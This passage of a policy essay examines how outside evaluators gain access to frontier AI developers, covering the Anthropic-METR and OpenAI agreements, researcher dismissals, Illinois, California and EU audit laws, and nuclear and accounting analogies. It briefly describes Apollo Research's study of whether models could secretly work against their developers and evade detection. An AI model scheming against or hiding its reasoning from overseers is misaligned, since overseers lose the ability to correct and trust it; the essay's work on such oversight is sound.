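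The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with its open letter, which set out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of AI companies, keep editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them reveal how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of its staff.
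3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive them.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff, but not access to sensitive customer data.

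The first and third conditions can conflict. The Forum allows companies to redact information to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, so an evaluator with full editorial control over its conclusions may still be unable to publish the evidence for them. The redaction deadline and narrower confidentiality agreements requested in the letter would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a critical trade secret.

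In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and preventing an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

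Both safeguards would protect secrets, but they have drawbacks. Staff are less likely to describe a manager's mistake while another employee is listening. A ban on working for two developers would make it harder to compare developers. If the ban covered whole organisations as well as individuals, each evaluator would also have fewer clients, so losing one would matter more.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it did not want approval rights over the full text, and that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

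Anthropic disputes how widely it sought control but confirms it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's description of its normal practice matches the Hugging Face report but not the monitoring trial, where the evaluators could not disclose redactions independently. Neither reply contradicts the report that the companies privately asked for more control than their public statements suggested. Public pressure may have helped, because one source said Anthropic had already softened its position by 8 October.

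### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the agreement gives six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

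Anthropic can't block METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly criticise those redactions without revealing what was removed. These terms are much closer to the Forum's conditions than those of the Hugging Face inquiry were. Excluding model architecture could still matter, because a design change might make a model's reasoning harder for people to read, and evaluators would want to know about that early.

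METR's agreement belongs to the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, and evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as at the second level |

SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a trial review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish when the review is finished. A small first project is a sensible way to test whether an evaluator can keep secrets, but SecureBio has to write its review knowing that Anthropic will decide whether it moves up a level.

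In October, Anthropic was also discussing work with Hugging Face and still settling terms with Accenture's Faculty. Faculty's work is meant to include model evaluations, attempts to defeat safeguards and checks on whether models behave as intended. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators have to be independent of the developer and, for example, should not own its shares or receive its funding. Anthropic's payments to Faculty are hard to reconcile with that rule, unless the rule doesn't count fees as funding.

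METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows that redaction can limit even a well-informed evaluator. The project was separate from the embedding agreement and began before it. METR received internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but redactions prevented it from giving more detailed estimates.

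Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The second reason is stronger because it also concerns the public interest. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. A second evaluator or a public body could read the full version in confidence and check whether the evidence supports those conclusions, without helping other developers go faster.

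The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could still answer a few well-chosen questions. Sending more would be difficult for METR, which is small and also works with other developers.

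### Three dismissals

Evaluators working inside a company also rely on employees willing to help them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The company gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to his post, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thinks the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property, KJZZ reports.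 Wang warned that remaining employees would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

OpenAI's research leaders give a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They say an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also say the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had written about in an open letter, and deny that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specific details.

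Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. Both could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule in a conversation that an evaluator needed to have. Either way, other researchers who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to keep their answers to evaluators short.

A clear written rule would reduce this danger. The developer could list the subjects that any employee may discuss with an embedded evaluator, and make the evaluator responsible for keeping the answers confidential. An employee who kept to the list could not then lose her job for being too helpful. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. In their letter, the three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed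 and was finalising contracts.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It linked the agreements to its commitments under September's White House accord but, as thezvi points out, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. His long extracts from the announcements show how much the agreements differ.

| Evaluator | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
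| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
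| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

If all six of Apollo's people work full-time for the four months, they will put in about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three researchers who spent six days on the Hugging Face incident.

Apollo has divided its broad question into four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
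- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did attempt it, overseers could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim needs different evidence, so Apollo can reject one without judging the model as a whole. The first requires training data and records of how OpenAI changed the training. The third requires logs of internal deployment. The fourth affects how reassuring the second and third are, because finding no sign of subversion means little if the signs would not have been visible. The design also follows from Apollo's earlier argument that testing only the final checkpoint is not enough to find scheming. Apollo wanted outsiders to examine intermediate checkpoints, reward signals and how the developer had responded to warnings during training.

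Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal deployment and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a stricter rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents reports from relying on rumours or misunderstandings, but it could also suppress the most useful thing an employee knows, such as a manager's spoken instruction to skip a test. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. As with Grossman's silent seller, readers can then draw their own inferences, although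 they may not know how serious the missing information is.

In its first assessment, METR can set priorities within one training run and sample that run's checkpoints, records and monitoring data. METR had asked for a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed to a second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results influence release decisions.

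Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It will use its own software to study the models' internal calculations and help OpenAI correct faults in training. It looks much like contract work to thezvi, who also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its findings may make models safer, but the work is second-party evaluation as Bommasani and colleagues define it, with some publication added.

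Critics compared these agreements with the "employee-like access" to internal systems that Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could use Slack, the company's internal messaging service (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before they discuss anything of substance, so an employee with a complaint about a manager can't raise it privately.

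Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams, and that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these objections are based on the published terms. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

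OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they were testing. According to ITPro, OpenAI is prepared to share resources including source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents.

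These defences are reasonable for a first trial, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept its promise. An ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission to talk to a colleague from another team. The lack of standards doesn't explain the narrower access either, because Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier without any standards to follow. A narrow assessment can still be valuable, and Apollo may learn more by testing four claims for four months than by browsing OpenAI's messages for a week. But OpenAI chose the subjects together with the evaluators, so a clean result on all of them would be little evidence about other subjects.

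### Coming to share the host's outlook

A guaranteed contract and full editorial control can protect an evaluator from the fear of losing access, but not from every pressure. Over months of working alongside a developer's staff, she learns their vocabulary, hears their reasons for each shortcut and gets to like them. She may come to regard the company's assumptions as common sense and stop asking the questions a stranger would ask. She may also start to think of the company as a future employer.

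Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, UA.News reports. But when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim in 2009 to review its supervision of banks after the financial crisis, he found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks.

American nuclear plants offer a more detailed model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at commercial reactors since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. Federal rules give them the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. The plant has to provide them with an office and can't warn its staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. Plants help fund the NRC through compulsory fees, but they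 can't choose the inspectors, dismiss them or edit their reports.

The NRC also has rules to keep its inspectors from becoming too close to the plants. Inspectors can't own shares in companies the agency regulates, and they can normally spend no more than seven years at one site. Rotation brings in someone who hasn't got used to the plant's habits, but it loses the previous inspector's knowledge of them.

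A hypothetical example shows how to choose the length of an evaluator's term. Suppose an evaluator detects more of a developer's faults each year as she learns its systems, but reports a smaller share of them as she adopts the developer's views.

| Year | Faults detected | Share of those reported | Faults detected and reported | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 48% | 48% |
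| 2 | 70% | 90% | 63% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 82% | 66% | 59% |
| 4 | 85% | 72% | 61% | 59% |
| 5 | 87% | 60% | 52% | 58% |

The evaluator does her best work in the third year, but the developer's supervisors should keep her for a fourth, because she still does better that year than a newcomer would in a first year, and her yearly average over the term is still rising slightly. The average begins to fall in the fifth year. The best term is shorter if people adopt a company's outlook faster than this, or if its systems are easier to learn. On these figures, OpenAI's agreements of six weeks to four months would end long before the evaluators knew the company well or familiarity became a problem.

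Rotation would be harder in AI than at nuclear plants. An NRC inspector can move to another reactor and use what she has learned. AI companies fear that an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, for example, might take secrets with her. A waiting period would reduce that risk but would also keep scarce evaluators from work they are qualified to do.

Inspectors who work on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to contain the pressure. The damage had built up over years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the site. Congress's audit office concluded in 2004 that the agency should have noticed the problem but missed it because its inspections had produced incomplete and inaccurate information about the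 plant's condition.

Inspectors at nuclear plants have colleagues elsewhere who can question what they have come to accept. An embedded AI evaluator could have the same support if some of her organisation's staff stayed outside the developer and reviewed her drafts. These reviewers would need permission to see the confidential evidence, but they would not need to work on site, and ideally they would not know the engineers personally.

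## Laws and public bodies that require or perform outside evaluation

Federal law lets resident inspectors enter an American nuclear plant without warning. METR's researchers can work inside Anthropic only because the company agreed, and it could decline to renew the agreement.

A law can require developers to give evaluators access and penalise those that refuse. It can let somebody other than the developer appoint the evaluator, and protect evaluators and the employees who help them from retaliation. It can also set the consequences of a bad finding, such as publication, a fine or a delayed release. But a law, like a contract, is incomplete, because a judge can't tell how hard a tester searched for danger. Legislators therefore mostly regulate things that officials can check, such as documents, deadlines and fees.

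### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code requires independent assessments in certain situations. Signatories promise to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the new model is at least as safe as a similar one they have already assessed, or they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.

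Both exceptions favour the developer. It decides whether its new model is as safe as the old one before any outsider has tested it, and it can forgo outside evaluation when evaluators are scarce. However, the developer has to justify its decision to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

US states have gone further than Congress. California and New York have passed laws that require leading developers to publish safety frameworks, but according to the law firm Akerman, neither state had a clear way to check whether developers follow them. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering annual outside audits. New York's RAISE Act was passed without them, but Illinois kept them in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit, according to Skadden's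 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state's House of Representatives 110 to 0.

California's governor signed two further laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide which organisations are fit to verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor.

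At the federal level, developers have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. A company that ignored the accord would not break any law, although a false public claim to have followed it might count as deceptive. The FRONTIER Act was a bill and imposed no duties, and MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled that September.

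| Rule | Who must be evaluated | Who chooses and pays | What independence means | What becomes public | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most powerful models; outsiders required only by the code, with exceptions | Usually the developer | Evaluator doesn't depend on the developer and reaches its own conclusions | Summaries where needed to deal with a risk; fuller reports go to the AI Office | In force |
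| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | The developer | No financial interest in each other; fee can't depend on the result | A summary and a redacted report | Signed; takes effect in January 2027, audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | A developer that volunteers | No operational or management dependence; fee can't depend on the result | Criteria for verifiers | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
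| California AB 1405 | Nobody | A developer that wants or needs an audit | No job talks during an audit; no interest likely to impair judgement | A register of auditors | Signed; register due by January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers assess themselves | No outside auditor required | No rule for auditors | The developer's framework | Signed; main duties start in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies, by their own promise | No legal rule | No legal rule | No legal duty to publish | Signed but voluntary |

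### What an Illinois auditor checks

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor reports each year on whether a developer has substantially complied with its duties and whether it gives senior staff enough power to carry them out. The main duty is to publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

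The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on its premises, without copying it or taking notes. These limits protect secrets, but they make it harder for the auditor to notice when documents written months apart contradict each other.

An Illinois auditor doesn't have to test a model. If a developer promised 500 hours of biological testing, the auditor would check that the testing took place but would not have to judge whether 500 hours was enough. This gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including outside assessment and the risks of internal deployment, but it only has to describe the developer's approach to each. A developer that promised to use third parties "where appropriate"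 could probably pass an audit without using any.

Having to publish the audit report may affect developers more than the penalties do. A developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with any necessary redactions, and must generally describe and justify what it redacts. A developer that fails to arrange an audit or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 18 hours' revenue, so violating its framework could cost less than delaying a launch by a week. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

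Even the Illinois authorities are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report. The Act doesn't require the developer to give them a full copy, although legislators apparently expected officials to see some, since it exempts any full copies they hold from public-records requests. If officials could read every full report in confidence, they could check whether the redactions protect secrets or hide embarrassing findings.

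Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audit with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to very large online platforms and search engines. As in Illinois, these companies choose and pay their auditors. But if an audit is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The same firm can't audit a company for more than ten years in a row, and the Act restricts the other services it can sell to that company. Illinois could adopt all of these rules and still let developers choose their auditors.

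### What the laws leave to the developer

The Illinois law would disqualify an auditor in which the developer had invested. It is less clear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic counts as a financial interest. A developer can also replace its auditor after a critical report, which the Gujarat experiment prevented factories from doing.

California's AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Under such a rule, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the assessment. An earlier version of the bill would have prohibited auditors from working for the company for 12 months before or after the audit. The final version drops that restriction, but it does ban any relationship that would reasonably be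 expected to impair an auditor's judgement.

Much of today's AI evaluation might also fall outside these rules. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the law, which defines a covered audit as an assessment of controls necessary for compliance with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may not fit that definition. If it doesn't, a company could hire a tester with conflicts of interest for the most important work and use a registered auditor only for compliance audits.

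From 2029, California will bar unregistered people from selling covered audits and may deregister auditors who break the rules. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover the full cost and only 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could drive out small nonprofits. With 500 auditors, the fee would be $10,000 to $20,000.

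Protection for employees also has gaps. Illinois protects developers' staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Developers can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to suitable people inside the company. These provisions don't mention private auditors or embedded evaluators, so an employee who told METR about the same danger would have to rely on other laws. In California, AB 1405 also protects whistleblowers who work for the auditor, such as a tester whose manager had softened a report. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that a separate Californian law lets covered employees of AI developers sue over retaliation, but that only the state can seek civil penalties under that law.

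A federal law could replace some of these rules. Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of some or all of its own rules, but only if officials judge that standard at least equivalent, including on audits. Congress could still override the states with a weaker law. MLex reports that California's governor and major AI companies want national standards. These would spare developers from satisfying each state separately, but could end the Illinois audits before they begin.

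### Evaluators who work for a government

Some governments test models through their own institutes instead of requiring developers to hire outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce. Both are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers' fees, and both can work with intelligence and defence agencies that hold classified information about weapons.

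Neither the British nor the American government gave its institute legal power to demand an unreleased model or block its release. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) describes how unevenly developers kept their 2023 promise to share models with the British institute. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared theirs, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had given access before release. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. The full text wasn't public, and the announcement didn't explain what would happen if a developer ignored a bad result.

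Access has since improved in at least one case. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra included findings from the British institute. But the institute still depends on invitations, so it has some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with developers. Haven also notes that Britain's new Labour government signalled in 2024 that it would introduce binding rules for the most powerful AI. The government's September 2026 update on AI still listed no such bill.

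Governments also struggle to hire. Leading researchers at AI companies could earn nearly $1 million a year in 2024, according to Haven, and public agencies pay much less. A public institute can offer secret information, early access to several companies' models and a mission that some researchers prefer to a higher salary. These may attract good people for a few years, but some will then take jobs with the developers they tested.

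The European Commission has stronger powers, though they only took effect in August 2026. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can use these powers to investigate when a developer has used an exception in the code of practice or has refused to sign it, as Meta did. But officials also need the skill to interpret source code, and they have to compete for the same experts.

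Public evaluators are also exposed to politics. The American body began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and told it to test models for national security risks, but also to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. That September, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The criticisms may well have been correct, but the evaluation suited the administration's aims, and CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission because anyone could download the models. A similarly critical report about an American company would be a better test of CAISI's independence.

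Britain's AI Safety Institute also changed its name, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The department that runs the institute therefore wants Anthropic's help with those services while the institute's staff look for dangers in Anthropic's models.

### The agency that promoted and policed nuclear power

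The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a sharper version of this conflict. In 1954, Congress asked it both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. If the AEC's regulators required an expensive safeguard, its staff who promoted nuclear power would find it harder to persuade a company to build a reactor.

The conflict affected what the public learned. In 1957, the AEC published a study estimating that a very severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. It began updating the study in 1964, when companies were planning much larger reactors, and the new estimates were far worse. The AEC decided not to publish them, and the papers did not become public until 1973. Although it was the regulator, the AEC withheld bad news as disclosure theory predicts a seller would.

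Critics, including some of the AEC's own reactor researchers, also questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the agency in 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian reactors, while a different agency took over research and development. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power and could refuse a reactor a licence.

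The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so old habits persisted for a time after the separation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The later failure to notice the damage at the Davis-Besse plant had more to do with poor information. Creating a separate agency can remove a conflicting duty, but the agency still needs accurate information about the plants it regulates.

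The comparison with nuclear regulation suggests moving government AI evaluators out of departments whose job is to help the industry grow. The evaluators would also need a fixed budget and the right to publish without a minister's approval. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power came from its authority to license reactors as well as its separation from the promotion of nuclear power. A fully independent AI institute that could evaluate models only when invited would still have less influence over developers than the Atomic Energy Commission had over reactors.

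### Private verifiers with a public licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, sets out the system described earlier, in which AI companies would have to buy supervision from private regulators. A government would license only regulators that can show they know how to achieve its targets. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

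With private regulators, officials don't have to write detailed technical rules for a technology that changes every few months, but they still have to measure outcomes. They could count frauds or software failures and compare one private regulator's clients with another's. Counting wouldn't work for rare dangers such as AI-assisted pandemics. For those, the government would have to repeat some tests or plant faults for the private regulators to find, so it would still need expert staff.

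California first considered something close to this. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies for three-year terms. Each body would have had its own plan for controlling risks and could have withdrawn certificates from unsafe models. Developers would have joined voluntarily, in return for legal protection if a certified model hurt someone. By mid-2026, the bill provided for a state commission and no longer included certificates. It then covered both checks of legal compliance and assessments against "an advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law kept only the task of choosing competent verifiers and setting rules for them.

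Its sponsor, Jerry McNerney, argued that AI needs more oversight as the public learns about its possible dangers, CIO Dive reports. The final version adds little oversight by itself, but a list of approved verifiers would be useful to insurers and customers, and to lawmakers if they later made verification compulsory.

### Who checks the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after Enron, to register the firms that audit public companies, set standards, inspect samples of their work and punish poor auditors. Companies and brokers fund it through a levy, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and budget. The AI version would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

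Some evidence suggests that such inspections help. Some foreign governments used to prevent the PCAOB from inspecting auditors of companies listed in the United States, while others allowed it. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, compared auditors in the two groups of countries in 2016. Auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised experiment in Gujarat.

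Inspections have not made bad audits rare. In 2023, inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed, although the inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG also compromised the inspections between 2015 and 2017 by obtaining secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, some of them through former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. An overseer of AI auditors would recruit from an even smaller pool of people and would need strict rules about staff moving between it and the auditors it oversees.

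### Objections to compulsory verification

If developers can choose between licensed verifiers, the most lenient may win the most business. The same risk exists in Europe's medical device market, where manufacturers choose and pay the private bodies that certify their products. In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* presented plans for a dangerously flawed hip implant and found certifiers who seemed ready to approve it. Two years earlier, French officials had discovered that the manufacturer PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone, although the German inspection body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it.

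The European Union responded by supervising certifiers more strictly and making surprise inspections compulsory. The number of approved bodies fell from about 80 to about 20 when the new rules took effect in 2021, and the resulting queues forced the EU to extend its deadlines. An overseer can therefore stop verifiers from competing on leniency by removing the worst ones, but developers may then face long waits. Assigning verifiers at random would end this competition without closing any of them, provided that all were competent.

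Another objection is that compulsory audits turn into box-ticking. An auditor who has to certify hundreds of procedures may have no time left to investigate a strange answer from the model, and a developer may prefer it that way. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected, instead of only validating the company's methods. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. This freedom makes audits harder to compare and lets a lazy auditor do less, so the overseer would have to review how well the auditor looked for risks as well as the completed forms.

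Qualified people are in short supply, and the size of the shortage depends on how many companies the law covers. If six developers each needed an annual audit that took 12 people four months, the work would occupy 24 people full-time, compared with 800 if the law covered 200 companies. Illinois limits its rule to the largest developers and delays the audits until 2028, which gives auditors time to recruit. It also lets an audit firm qualify through experience of hiring technical experts, so an accounting firm could supply the auditing skills and bring in specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia for the same reason, along with tiered accreditation so that a group could qualify in a single subject.

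The objection to legal protection for certified developers is that they may take less care. Suppose an extra safeguard costs a developer 4 and prevents 10 of expected harm to other people. If victims would recover half of their losses in court, the safeguard saves the developer 5 in damages, so the developer installs it. If a certificate makes claims so difficult that victims recover only a fifth, the safeguard saves the developer only 2, so the developer leaves it out and society loses a net 6. The certificate then makes the model more dangerous, unless the verifier requires the safeguard.

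Supporters can reply that legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for examination, and that a good verifier may find faults that a distant threat of lawsuits would not. How much protection developers get depends on the details of the law. The first version of California's certificate would have given developers a defence against claims of injury or property damage. The next would only have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and a victim could have overturned that presumption with evidence of carelessness. Under the final law, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case. A developer can cite a thorough audit as evidence of care, but a victim can still argue that the auditor never looked for the fault that caused the harm.
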